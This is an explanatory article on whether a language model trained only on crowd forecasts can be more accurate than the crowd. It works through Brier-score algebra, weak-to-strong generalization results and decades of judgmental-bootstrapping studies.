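# Can a model trained to match crowd forecasts become more accurate than the crowd?

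## What is a crowd forecast, and how is a model trained to match one?

A crowd forecast is one probability that combines many people's judgements about whether an event will happen. It can be the mean or median of the probabilities people gave, the average forecast of an expert panel, or the price in a market where people bet on the event. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a large tournament to find out which ways of producing such forecasts work best. AI researchers have recently begun to train large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) on crowd forecasts. These models can produce a probability when given a question and some news.

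### One question, from first forecasts to outcome

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of AI, disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16%.

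A crowd forecast depends on how the individual forecasts are combined. If two people forecast 8% and 16%, the mean and the median are both 12%. If a third person forecasts 40%, the mean rises to 21.3%, but the median rises only to 16%, because it doesn't depend on how far the highest forecast is above the others. A third method converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), averages those, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 18.2%.

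Forecasting platforms add their own refinements. Metaculus, which asks users directly for probabilities, publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed the intelligence tournament, where the organisers gave the most accurate forecasters over ten times the weight of a middling one and then "extremized" the average, pushing it away from 50%. With the setting the organisers used for ordinary teams, 21.3% would become about 12%.

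A market produces a single number through trading. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.40 corresponds to a probability of roughly 40%. In a market on the Olympiad question at Manifold, a site that uses play money, one trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the bet was a bargain but complained that it would tie up the money for years, which is one reason a price can differ from what traders believe. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites another, the economist Charles Manski's caution about reading prices as probabilities when traders' beliefs differ. The displayed price also depends on the site's convention. Polymarket, a real-money site, shows the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell ($0.37 if these are $0.34 and $0.40), but switches to the last traded price when the two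 are more than $0.10 apart.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard, and the Manifold price jumped to 93%. Commenters under Christiano's post disagreed about whether the result met the terms of the bet yet. For the arithmetic here, we treat the outcome as Yes and record it as 1 (a No would be 0).

The two standard reasons for combining opinions, according to Atanasov and colleagues, are that people hold different information and that their individual errors partly cancel. Errors cancel less when people err in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which compared the forecasts in a large tournament with later events, includes an example. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters (people with outstanding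 records in earlier tournaments) and $3.50 among specialists in the field. The actual cost was $7.50. Taking the median did not correct the optimism in either group, because forecasters within each group tended to err in the same direction.

### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast probability and outcome. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets exactly 0.25. On a single question it is just one squared gap:

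| Forecast on the Olympiad question | Score if Yes | Score if No |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Mean with the imagined third person, 21.3% | 0.619 | 0.046 |
| Market price, 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Some papers use an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so their numbers need halving for yes/no questions. On this scale, Atanasov and colleagues found that over 136 questions, team forecasts from ordinary participants averaged 0.203 and those from small teams of superforecasters averaged 0.156. Markets and direct polling were statistically tied. A crowd's accuracy can therefore vary, and here it depended a good deal more on who was in the crowd than on how the organisers collected the opinions.

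Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to measure this, which is to sort forecasts into bins, perhaps five percentage points wide, and average the gaps between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) plots such a comparison for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and shows that events it had put at 60 to 70% happened only about half the time.

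A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If half of all questions come out Yes, a forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. In the tournament data, the ordinary teams and the superforecaster teams had almost the same, very small, calibration error (0.008 and 0.009 on the 0-to-2 scale). The superforecasters' whole advantage came from being better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

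### The part of the score nobody can avoid

Suppose an event has true chance p and a forecaster says f. With probability p the outcome is 1 and the score is (1 − f)². Otherwise the outcome is 0 and the score is f². The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), does not contain f, so no forecast can reduce it. The second term is avoidable, and is zero only when f equals p.

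Take the question "Will this fair die show a six?" Here p is 1/6 and the unavoidable part of the expected Brier score is 0.139. A forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.153, and a forecast of 30% has one of 0.157. The best forecast is 1/6. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, which makes the Brier score a *proper* scoring rule. Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the same die to test a naive rule that awards the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecast of 5% scores 0.80 on average and the honest 17% scores 0.72, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

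The meaning of p is clear for a die, but for the Olympiad question it has to mean something like the share of Yes outcomes among cases that look the same on all the available evidence. Nobody can observe that share directly, and one outcome provides little evidence about it, so it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. Christiano's 8% forecast, for example, scored 0.846 when the answer turned out to be Yes, and the score would be the same whether 8% was far too low or exactly right.

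The formula also simplifies comparisons, because p(1 − p) is the same for everyone who forecasts the same question. The difference between two forecasters' expected scores therefore depends only on their distances from p. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the crowd forecasts 60%, for an expected score of 0.2200. A model that forecasts 65% does better, at 0.2125. A model that forecasts 58% does worse, at 0.2244, even though it is closer than the first model to the crowd's forecast. So a model can move closer to the crowd's forecast while becoming less accurate, or the reverse.

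### Two kinds of label, two ways to train

A label is the number a model learns to reproduce for a given question. For the Olympiad question, a developer could use the outcome, 1, or a crowd forecast such as the market price, 0.40. An *outcome-trained model* learns from outcomes. An *imitation-trained model* is one whose only training labels for forecasting are crowd forecasts. Both normally start from an LLM already trained on a vast amount of text, so neither learns about the world from the labels alone.

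The older way to train is supervised fitting. The model gives a probability f, a formula measures its gap from the label y, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the gap. The usual formulas are squared error, (f − y)², and cross-entropy, −[y ln f + (1 − y) ln(1 − f)]. Both are lowest when f equals y. If several questions look the same to the model but have different labels, the average label is the best single answer under either formula. A model can therefore learn probabilities from outcomes, even though each outcome is recorded as 0 or 1. For example, seven 1s and three 0s move its forecast towards 70%, as do ten crowd forecasts that average 70%.

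Reinforcement learning instead scores whole answers. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, a program computes a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Levy used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question many times, usually 16 in his runs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. For crowd labels, his reward was the negative squared error, or the negative cross-entropy, between the model's probability and the market price.

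With four answers instead of sixteen, the rewards on the Olympiad question would look like this:

| Model's answer | Reward with crowd label 0.40 | Reward with outcome label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.0400 | −0.6400 |
| 35% | −0.0025 | −0.4225 |
| 50% | −0.0100 | −0.2500 |
| 90% | −0.2500 | −0.0100 |
| Group average | −0.0756 | −0.3306 |

The crowd label strengthens every answer except 90%, and it strengthens 35% the most. The outcome label strengthens 90% and 50% and weakens the other two. If no AI had reached gold, the outcome label would have been 0 and would have weakened only the 90% answer. These swings average out over thousands of questions, but the direction of any one training step depends partly on luck.

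### Why anyone uses crowd labels

The simplest reason to train on market prices rather than outcomes is that a price is available today, while the event may be years off and some questions never get a clean outcome. Levy could train on the current prices of the 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions on Polymarket without waiting for any of them to resolve. Using open questions also avoids a problem that Lee and colleagues describe. If an event happened before an LLM's training text ends, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, and then it gets no practice in forecasting.

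A probability also carries more information per question than an outcome label of 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening. The outcome label is off by 60 points if the event happens and by 40 if it doesn't, so its average squared error is 0.24. A crowd forecast that is off by 10 points has a squared error of 0.01. A developer would have to average the outcomes of 24 similar questions to get an error that small.

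Lee and colleagues roughly conclude that training should use the market's probability where similar questions are few, and outcomes where they are many. The advice to use outcomes assumes that the crowd's errors don't average out across similar questions. If the 10-point error is in the same direction every time, outcomes become more accurate than the crowd after those 24 questions, because their average keeps getting closer to 40% and the crowd's does not. But if the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, they average out as well, and the crowd's forecasts remain the more accurate labels however many questions there are.

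Levy used a simulation to compare training on probabilities with training on yes-or-no outcomes. He took school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. He trained one copy of a small model on the answers themselves and another on simulated coin flips, where an answer of 60 became 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the copy trained on answers got about 75% of the problems exactly right and the copy trained on coin flips about 65%, a gap of roughly four standard deviations across repeated runs. A third copy, rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format, got about 67.5%, so training on the coin flips had slightly reduced accuracy.

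The simulation probably overstates the advantage of crowd labels, because its probabilities were exactly correct and no real crowd's are. Levy also later noted that he had kept the step in GRPO that divides by the spread of rewards. Other researchers had found that leaving it out improves calibration, and he believes keeping it weakens his outcome-based results. The general point still holds because it follows from the arithmetic, but four standard deviations is not a reliable estimate of the advantage in real forecasting.

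Lee and colleagues warn that it will be difficult for a model trained on market predictions alone to surpass the market. Can a model trained to match crowd forecasts still give probabilities that are, on average, closer to the truth than those forecasts? If so, where does the extra accuracy come from, when none of its training labels recorded what happened?

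## Why should a model that copies the crowd be unable to beat it?

Lee and colleagues warn only that beating the crowd is "difficult", and they do not derive this claim. The intuition behind it is that a model that only reproduces what people did has no reason to do better than they did. This intuition is much older than LLM forecasting and applies to any model that learns by imitating people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from the same expectation in *Transcendence*, but describe a model that learned chess from records of games and sometimes played better than every player in those records.

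The claim that an imitation-trained model cannot be more accurate than the crowd forecasts in its training data is called the ceiling here. Written out in full, the argument for it goes like this:

1. Training rewards an imitation-trained model only for giving probabilities close to the crowd's.
2. The best possible result of such training is therefore a model that gives the crowd's own forecast on every question.
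3. A model that gives the crowd's own forecast on every question is exactly as accurate as the crowd.
4. Wherever a model's forecast differs from the crowd's, the difference is a mistake and costs accuracy.
5. So an imitation-trained model can equal the crowd at best.

Premise 1 is true by definition and premise 3 is obvious. The other two sound almost as safe, but both can be false.

### Two yardsticks

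The conclusion is about accuracy, and it is easy to confuse with the undisputed claim that no model can be closer to the crowd's forecast than the crowd itself. If we score a forecast f by its squared distance from the crowd forecast q, the crowd scores zero, and no model can score lower. A forecaster who knew the future and answered 100% on the Olympiad question would score 0.36 against the market price of 40%, which is worse than the 0 for a model that just repeated 40%, because this score counts any difference from the crowd as an error, even when the crowd is wrong.

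Levy used a measure of this kind, the negative cross-entropy between a model's forecasts and Polymarket prices, where higher is better. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model without this training, averaged −0.62. The small model was closer to the market, but the calculation doesn't use outcomes, so the scores don't measure which model was better at forecasting events. Even a forecast that matched the market exactly would not score zero. If the price is 40%, the best possible score is −0.67, which requires a forecast of exactly 40%.

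The disputed claim uses outcomes as the yardstick, so it is about whose average Brier score is lower on the same set of questions.

### What perfect training produces

Let x be the model's input, which consists of the question text, the date and the news articles. Let q be the crowd forecast and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Assume that the model has unlimited training data and fits it perfectly, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

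Under these assumptions, training leads to one particular forecast for each x, which is the average crowd forecast over all questions that share that x. In symbols,

f(x) = E[q|x],

where E means "average" and the bar means "among questions with this x". This is the earlier point that the average label is the best single answer under squared error or cross-entropy. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, use a more general lemma, which covers a whole family of error measures that includes squared error and the part of cross-entropy that training can change.

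So a perfectly trained model gives the crowd's *usual* forecast for questions of that kind. On any particular question, the crowd may have said something else. To find out who is more accurate, take all the questions with a given x and expand both Brier scores:

Crowd: E[(q − y)²|x] = E[q²|x] − 2E[qy|x] + E[y²|x]

Model: E[(f − y)²|x] = f² − 2f·E[y|x] + E[y²|x]

Now subtract the second line from the first. The last terms cancel. Because f is the average of q, the difference between E[q²|x] and f² is the variance of q among these questions, and the difference between E[qy|x] and f·E[y|x] is the covariance of q and y. Averaging over every x gives

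Brier(crowd) − Brier(model) = E[Var(q|x)] − 2E[Cov(q, y|x)].

The model is more accurate than the crowd when the right-hand side is positive.

Var(q|x) measures how much the crowd's forecasts vary among questions that look the same to the model. Cov(q, y|x) measures how well that variation tracks the outcomes, and it is positive if events happen more often when the crowd's forecast is higher than usual for those questions. E averages each term over all the questions. The model loses all of this variation, both the part that tracks outcomes and the part that doesn't, because it gives the same answer whenever x is the same.

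Suppose, for example, that a large group of questions look identical to the model. The crowd forecasts 50% on half of them and 70% on the other half, so the model learns to answer 60% on all of them. The variance of the crowd's forecasts is 0.01 regardless of the outcomes. Whether the model is more accurate than the crowd depends on how often the events occur in each half.

| Share of Yes where the crowd said 50% | Share of Yes where the crowd said 70% | Twice the covariance | Crowd's Brier score | Model's Brier score |
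|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 55% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the crowd could tell the two halves apart, and the model is less accurate because it ignores the difference. In the last row, the crowd's 20-point gap didn't reflect any difference in outcomes, so the model is more accurate because it ignores the gap. The middle row is the break-even point. In general, the crowd is more accurate on average if the outcomes shift by more than half as much as its forecasts, and the model is more accurate if they shift by less. For example, when the crowd is 10 points above its usual forecast for questions of that kind, the events must be more than 5 points more likely than usual for the crowd to be more accurate on average.

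### When the crowd can't be beaten

The simplest case is when x fully determines the crowd's forecast. The model then has no variation to average away, both terms are zero, and the model gives exactly the crowd's forecast on every question. This would happen if one of the news articles quoted the current market price. The model would learn to copy the price, and its Brier score would equal the market's.

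The crowd does better than the model when it has private information, meaning knowledge about the outcome that affects the crowd forecast but is missing from x. For example, traders might read local newspapers that the model's search tool doesn't cover, or the crowd forecast might be more recent than the news the model sees. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) proves that when one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, the better-informed forecast is more accurate, provided that both forecasts are correct given the information behind them. The paper treats forecasts made at different times as an important practical case of this.

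Suppose the crowd uses its private information perfectly, so that its forecasts are calibrated among questions with the same x (events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on). Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) show in *Partial Information Framework* that a calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The difference in the formula then becomes Var(q|x) − 2Var(q|x), or −Var(q|x). The model is therefore worse than the crowd by exactly the variance that the private information produces, as in the first row of the table.

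The imitation-trained model loses to the crowd because its news lacks information the crowd has, and training on outcomes instead would not fix that. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that if two forecasters both make perfect use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one has the better expected score. The two tie only if the extra information never changes the forecast. The theorem covers every strictly proper score and applies however the less-informed forecaster learned. When the crowd is right given everything it knows, its average forecast for each x equals the true share of Yes outcomes for that x, so an outcome-trained model with unlimited data would learn the same number.

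A model trained to copy a well-calibrated crowd can still beat it, because calibration over all questions together is a weaker condition than calibration among questions with the same x. Suppose half of all questions have a true chance of 80% and the other half 20%, and the model's news always shows which kind a question is. The crowd mixes up the two kinds one time in five, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and moderates its forecasts to allow for this. It forecasts 68% when it thinks the chance is high and 32% when it thinks the chance is low. Events then happen 68% of the time when the crowd forecasts 68%, so the crowd is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.218. A model trained to copy this crowd learns to forecast 61% on the first kind of question and 39% on the second. These forecasts are too close to 50%, but they are always on the correct side of it, and the model gets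 a better Brier score of 0.197.

### When the model wins

The crowd's mix-ups in that example are noise, meaning error that nobody could predict from x and that is unrelated to the outcome once x is fixed. The covariance in the formula's second term is therefore zero, and the model is more accurate than the crowd by the full variance of the noise. Xu and colleagues prove the matching result for a student model that learns from a teacher model's labels. If the student's forecast equals the teacher's average forecast, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by exactly the variance that the averaging removed. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes the same mechanism for imitators in general, on the condition that the sources' errors are uncorrelated.

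Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use geometry to reach a similar conclusion. They study strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones and end up better than their teachers. They treat the rules that the student could learn as points in a region with no dents, and the teacher's labels as a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the labels. If the true answers also lie in the region, then the lines from the student to the labels and from the student to the truth form at least a right angle. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the student's squared error is then smaller than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between student and teacher, which they call the misfit.

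Under the theorem, a student can beat its labels only if it doesn't match them exactly. For a perfectly trained forecasting model, this misfit is E[Var(q|x)], the first term of the formula. The theorem has no counterpart to the second term because Charikar and colleagues assume that the student could work out the true answers from what it sees. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) keeps this assumption when it extends the theorem to cross-entropy, which also requires swapping the usual roles of label and forecast in the training objective. The assumption is reasonable when a small model labels film reviews for a larger one, but it fits poorly when some traders in a market know things that never reached the model's news.

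### Noise and private information together

A real crowd will have some of each. Suppose that its forecast is the true chance given x, plus a shift due to private information that it weighs correctly, plus independent noise. Both parts add to the variance of q, but only the private information adds to the covariance with the outcome. The formula then reduces to

Brier(crowd) − Brier(model) = noise variance − private-information variance.

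The model is therefore more accurate than the crowd if noise typically moves the crowd's forecast further than private information does. If noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and private information one of 8, the difference is 0.05² − 0.08² = −0.0039, and the crowd is more accurate. If noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and private information one of 5, the difference is 0.10² − 0.05² = +0.0075, and the model is more accurate. The gap between ordinary teams and superforecaster teams in the intelligence tournament was 0.047, about six times the model's gain in the second example.

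With the first pair of numbers, the misfit between model and crowd is 0.05² + 0.08² = 0.0089, and the model loses to the crowd by 0.0039. Charikar and colleagues' theorem allows the misfit to be read as a gain when there is no private information, but reading it that way here would wrongly predict that the model beats the crowd by 0.0089.

The mixed case seems impossible to settle without numbers like these. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that scores need not rank two forecasters in any fixed order when neither one's forecasts contain all the information in the other's. This applies to a noisy crowd with private information and a model that averages the crowd's forecasts, because the model lacks the private information but has x without the noise.

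The variance of the crowd's forecasts can't settle the question either. Standard statistical models treat extra variance as extra error, while Satopää and colleagues' framework treats it as extra information. They found that their framework combined forecasts better than noise-based methods did, both on data from the intelligence tournament and on 416 students' guesses of people's weights. This is some reason not to assume that disagreement is mostly noise. But their data concern differences between individuals, and a crowd forecast has already averaged over many of those.

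The simple subtraction also assumes that the crowd weighs its private information correctly. Suppose a rumour changes the chance of an event by 4 points, but traders move the price by 10. The chance has moved less than half as far as the price, so a model that ignores the rumour is more accurate than the crowd. Its Brier score is better by 0.002 if such rumours raise the price as often as they lower it. An imitation-trained model can therefore beat a crowd that has private information and no noise.

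### The errors that the model keeps

So far we have assumed that the crowd is right on average for each x, but often it won't be. A shared error is one that recurs across similar questions, so a model can learn it from the labels. For example, superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen, which would be a shared error if the same optimism affected their forecasts for other new technologies.

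In the last row of the table, the crowd says 50% or 70% for no good reason and the model predicts 60%. If only 50% of the events happened in each half, the crowd's Brier score would rise to 0.27 and the model's to 0.26. The model would still have an advantage of 0.01, but a forecaster who knew that the right answer was 50% would score 0.25, and training on more crowd labels would not move the model towards 50%.

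The algebra shows why. Write p(x) for the true chance given x and b(x) for the shared error. Since b(x) is the same for every question with a given x, it adds nothing to either the variance or the covariance, and it cancels out of the comparison. But the model's forecast is now p(x) + b(x), and its Brier score is

E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] + E[b(x)²].

An outcome-trained model with unlimited data would avoid the second term. An imitation-trained model can't, so it may be more accurate than the crowd and still have large errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and the shared error is 20 points on every question, averaging removes 0.01 of avoidable error and leaves 0.04. Some evidence from another task suggests that this proportion is realistic there. When Xu and colleagues had small language models label Amazon reviews for larger ones, bias contributed much more to the larger models'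 error than variance did.

Shared error also includes error from evidence that the crowd overlooks. If forecasters never read a certain kind of report, their forecasts don't respond to it, and a model that fits those forecasts perfectly will learn not to respond to it either, even when the report is in x. A model that fits the forecasts imperfectly might still use the report.

### How much the assumptions matter

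Unlimited data is a demanding assumption because two forecasting questions almost never come with identical news. A real model has to average over a finite number of questions that are merely similar. For this case, a second theorem by Charikar and colleagues adds error terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of labelled examples. If the constants in these terms were 1, training on 10,000 labelled questions could add up to 0.1 of error, thirteen times the gain of 0.0075 in the favourable case above. Lowering that limit to 0.0075 would take about 300 million questions. The theorem gives a worst case, and a model that starts with broad knowledge of the world probably needs far fewer. Still, ordinary training error could easily cancel a small gain.

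A perfectly fitted model also has no noise of its own. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several reward formulas for training a forecasting model, and splits each change in Brier score into bias, information and noise. With two of the formulas, forecasts became noisier during training, which offset part of the gain from lower bias and better information. If the crowd has no shared error, any gap between the model's forecast and the crowd's average for that x reduces accuracy. A 5-point gap would add 0.0025 to the Brier score, a third of the 0.0075.

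The assumption about test questions matters because the formula compares the model with the crowd it learned from, on the same kind of question it was trained on. A model trained on heavily traded markets and tested on thinly traded ones, whose prices are noisier, could comfortably beat the thin markets without being any more accurate than the crowd that supplied its labels.

### Which premise fails

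Premise 2, that perfect training yields the crowd's forecast on every question, fails whenever x doesn't fully determine that forecast. This must nearly always be the case, since the news rarely reveals which forecasters took part or when they last updated. Lee and colleagues' model of a market includes random error that depends on who participated. In Levy's experiments, the models stopped improving at the same distance from Polymarket prices whatever their size, and he attributed this limit to the news summaries they worked from.

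Because premise 2 is false, the model will differ from the crowd. The difference can help only if premise 4, that every departure from the crowd's forecast reduces accuracy, is also false. Premise 4 holds on average when the crowd has private information, weighs it correctly and has little noise. It fails when the noise variance exceeds the private-information variance, or when the crowd overreacts badly enough to what it knows. Lee and colleagues' "difficult" is therefore defensible as a guess about how these quantities compare in real markets, but the stronger claim that copying a crowd can never produce a more accurate model is wrong.

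A developer can reduce one of the two quantities, the crowd's private information, by giving the model more of what the forecasters knew. That information becomes part of x, where the model can use it, and the noise stays the same. (If the new material includes the crowd's forecast itself, the model goes back to copying.) If the crowd weighs its information correctly, the model's advantage then rises towards the noise variance but can't exceed it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, a perfectly trained imitator could beat such a crowd by at most 0.0009.

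## Can a model beat the crowd by removing its noise?

If a crowd weighs its information correctly, a model trained to imitate it can improve on it by at most the variance of the crowd's noise. That gain depends on how much noise remains after a platform combines many people's judgements. The oldest evidence comes from individual judges. In the 1960s, psychologists began fitting simple formulas to experts' predictions, without using the actual outcomes, and found that the formulas usually predicted better than the experts. This technique is called judgmental bootstrapping.

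### Twenty-nine psychologists and their formulas

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the test results of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Without using the diagnoses, Goldberg then ran a linear regression for each psychologist to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings.

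Goldberg used the diagnoses only to compare accuracy. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas fitted to those ratings averaged 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. To test the formulas on patients not used to fit them, Goldberg fitted each one to a tenth of the patients and compared it with its psychologist on the rest. The formula was more accurate in 72% of these comparisons.

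He thought the model did better because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same scores twice may give two different ratings because of boredom, fatigue or distraction, while a weighted sum gives the same answer every time. The improvement was small, though. A regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, so removing inconsistency closed about a sixth of the gap between the average psychologist and the best linear formula.

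### The lens model equation

Goldberg's analysis uses an equation from the "lens model", a framework for studying how people use several clues (cues) to judge something they can't observe directly. It splits the correlation between judgements and outcomes into parts:

judge's accuracy = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues. Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of a linear formula fitted to those ratings, so it's high for a consistent judge. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it's high if the judge weighs the cues about right. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, and it's positive if the judge's departures from the formula fitted to their ratings tend to be in the right direction.

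The formula fitted to the judge has an accuracy of G · Re. Replacing the judge with the formula removes the loss from inconsistency (Rs rises to 1), but also removes the C term. Suppose G = 0.9, Re = 0.7 and Rs = 0.8. If C = 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50 and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C = 0.3, the C term adds 0.13 to the judge's accuracy, which brings it to about 0.63, almost the same as the formula's.

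The general formula for Brier scores involves the same trade-off, but the imitator compares better with the judge on correlation than on squared error. A fitted formula's predictions are less spread out than the judge's, and correlation ignores spread. In the tied example, if we rescale the judge's ratings to minimize their squared error, that error is 0.60 of the outcomes' variance. A formula fitted to those rescaled ratings has an error of 0.62, so it narrowly loses instead of tying. With C = 0, the formula still clearly wins, with an error of 0.65 against the judge's 0.75.

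### How general is the effect?

*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed eleven comparisons, on subjects from loan defaults to advertising sales. The formulas were more accurate than the experts in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two. They were less accurate in by far the largest study, in which 116 interviewers rated the "probability of success" of 26,197 Israeli conscripts. The researchers compared these ratings with the conscripts' disciplinary offences over three years, which isn't quite what the interviewers had been asked to predict. The interviewers' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the outcomes, compared with 0.216 for formulas based on six narrower ratings.

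The form of the regression can also determine whether a formula beats the person it models. In a study of 43 bank loan officers who predicted bankruptcies, 77% of the officers beat their formulas. Goldberg later reanalysed the same judgements after transforming the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and 72% of the formulas beat their officers.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered a much larger set of results, from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their formulas. The formulas' figure, G · Re, may be somewhat too high because it comes from the same cases that the researchers used to fit the formulas.

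The formulas' average advantage combines 0.11 for novices with only 0.01 for experts, a difference that matters for crowds of skilled forecasters. The experts weren't much more consistent than the novices. The main difference was that experts often had a good reason when they departed from their usual rule, so their C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices.

Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concludes that bootstrapping improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". A slight improvement fits the evidence well, but "almost any" looks too strong when the judges are experts.

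### Dawes's objection

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, one of the people who proposed the noise explanation, later offered a rival one. In 1971 he wrote that a fitted formula works because it extracts an expert's valid principles and leaves out the erratic way the expert applies them. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he withdrew this explanation, writing "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to build formulas with random weights. The assistant coded each cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, then built 10,000 formulas for each task by drawing the size of each weight at random.

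Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives the average correlations with the outcomes:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
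| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas did about as well as the fitted ones, and the formulas with equal weights did better in every row. If the experts' weights are no better than random ones, fitting a formula to an expert can't capture much knowledge about how to weigh the cues. Dawes instead explains the results by saying that linear formulas in general suit these tasks and that their predictions barely depend on the exact weights. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

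The fitted formulas still beat the judges who supplied their labels, so the objection doesn't show that a model can be only as accurate as the people it learns from. Noise may still have been the judges' weakness, since a formula with random weights is just as consistent as a fitted one. But the objection does suggest that some of the improvement comes from the researcher's choice of a simple rule and from what people already knew about the direction of each cue. By analogy, a forecasting LLM might beat the crowd because of what it learned before it saw any crowd forecasts.

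For probability forecasts, the labels also teach an imitation-trained model the crowd's probability scale, which random weights can't supply. Random weights can rank events from less to more likely, and a good ranking improves correlation. But a Brier score also depends on whether the forecast is 20% or 60%.

### When the judge is already an average

Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies of combined judgements, so their 259 tasks provide no direct evidence about crowds. In the nearest parallel, Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and fitted a formula to the averages.

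| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the fitted formula (Rs) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Gain from perfect consistency | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Loss of the C term | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Accuracy of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the fitted formula | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The gain and loss in the table are calculated from Goldberg's rounded figures. For a typical psychologist, the gain from consistency was larger than the loss. Averaging halved the gain, because it had already cancelled out much of the inconsistency, but the loss stayed about the same. The formula fitted to the group was therefore slightly less accurate than the group itself. Goldberg also noted that averaging people improved accuracy more (to 0.35) than fitting formulas to individuals did (to 0.31).

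A more flexible model might have kept the valid judgement that the linear formula missed. The psychologists had seen only the 11 scores, so that judgement must have come from combinations of those scores, which a flexible model could learn while removing only the noise.

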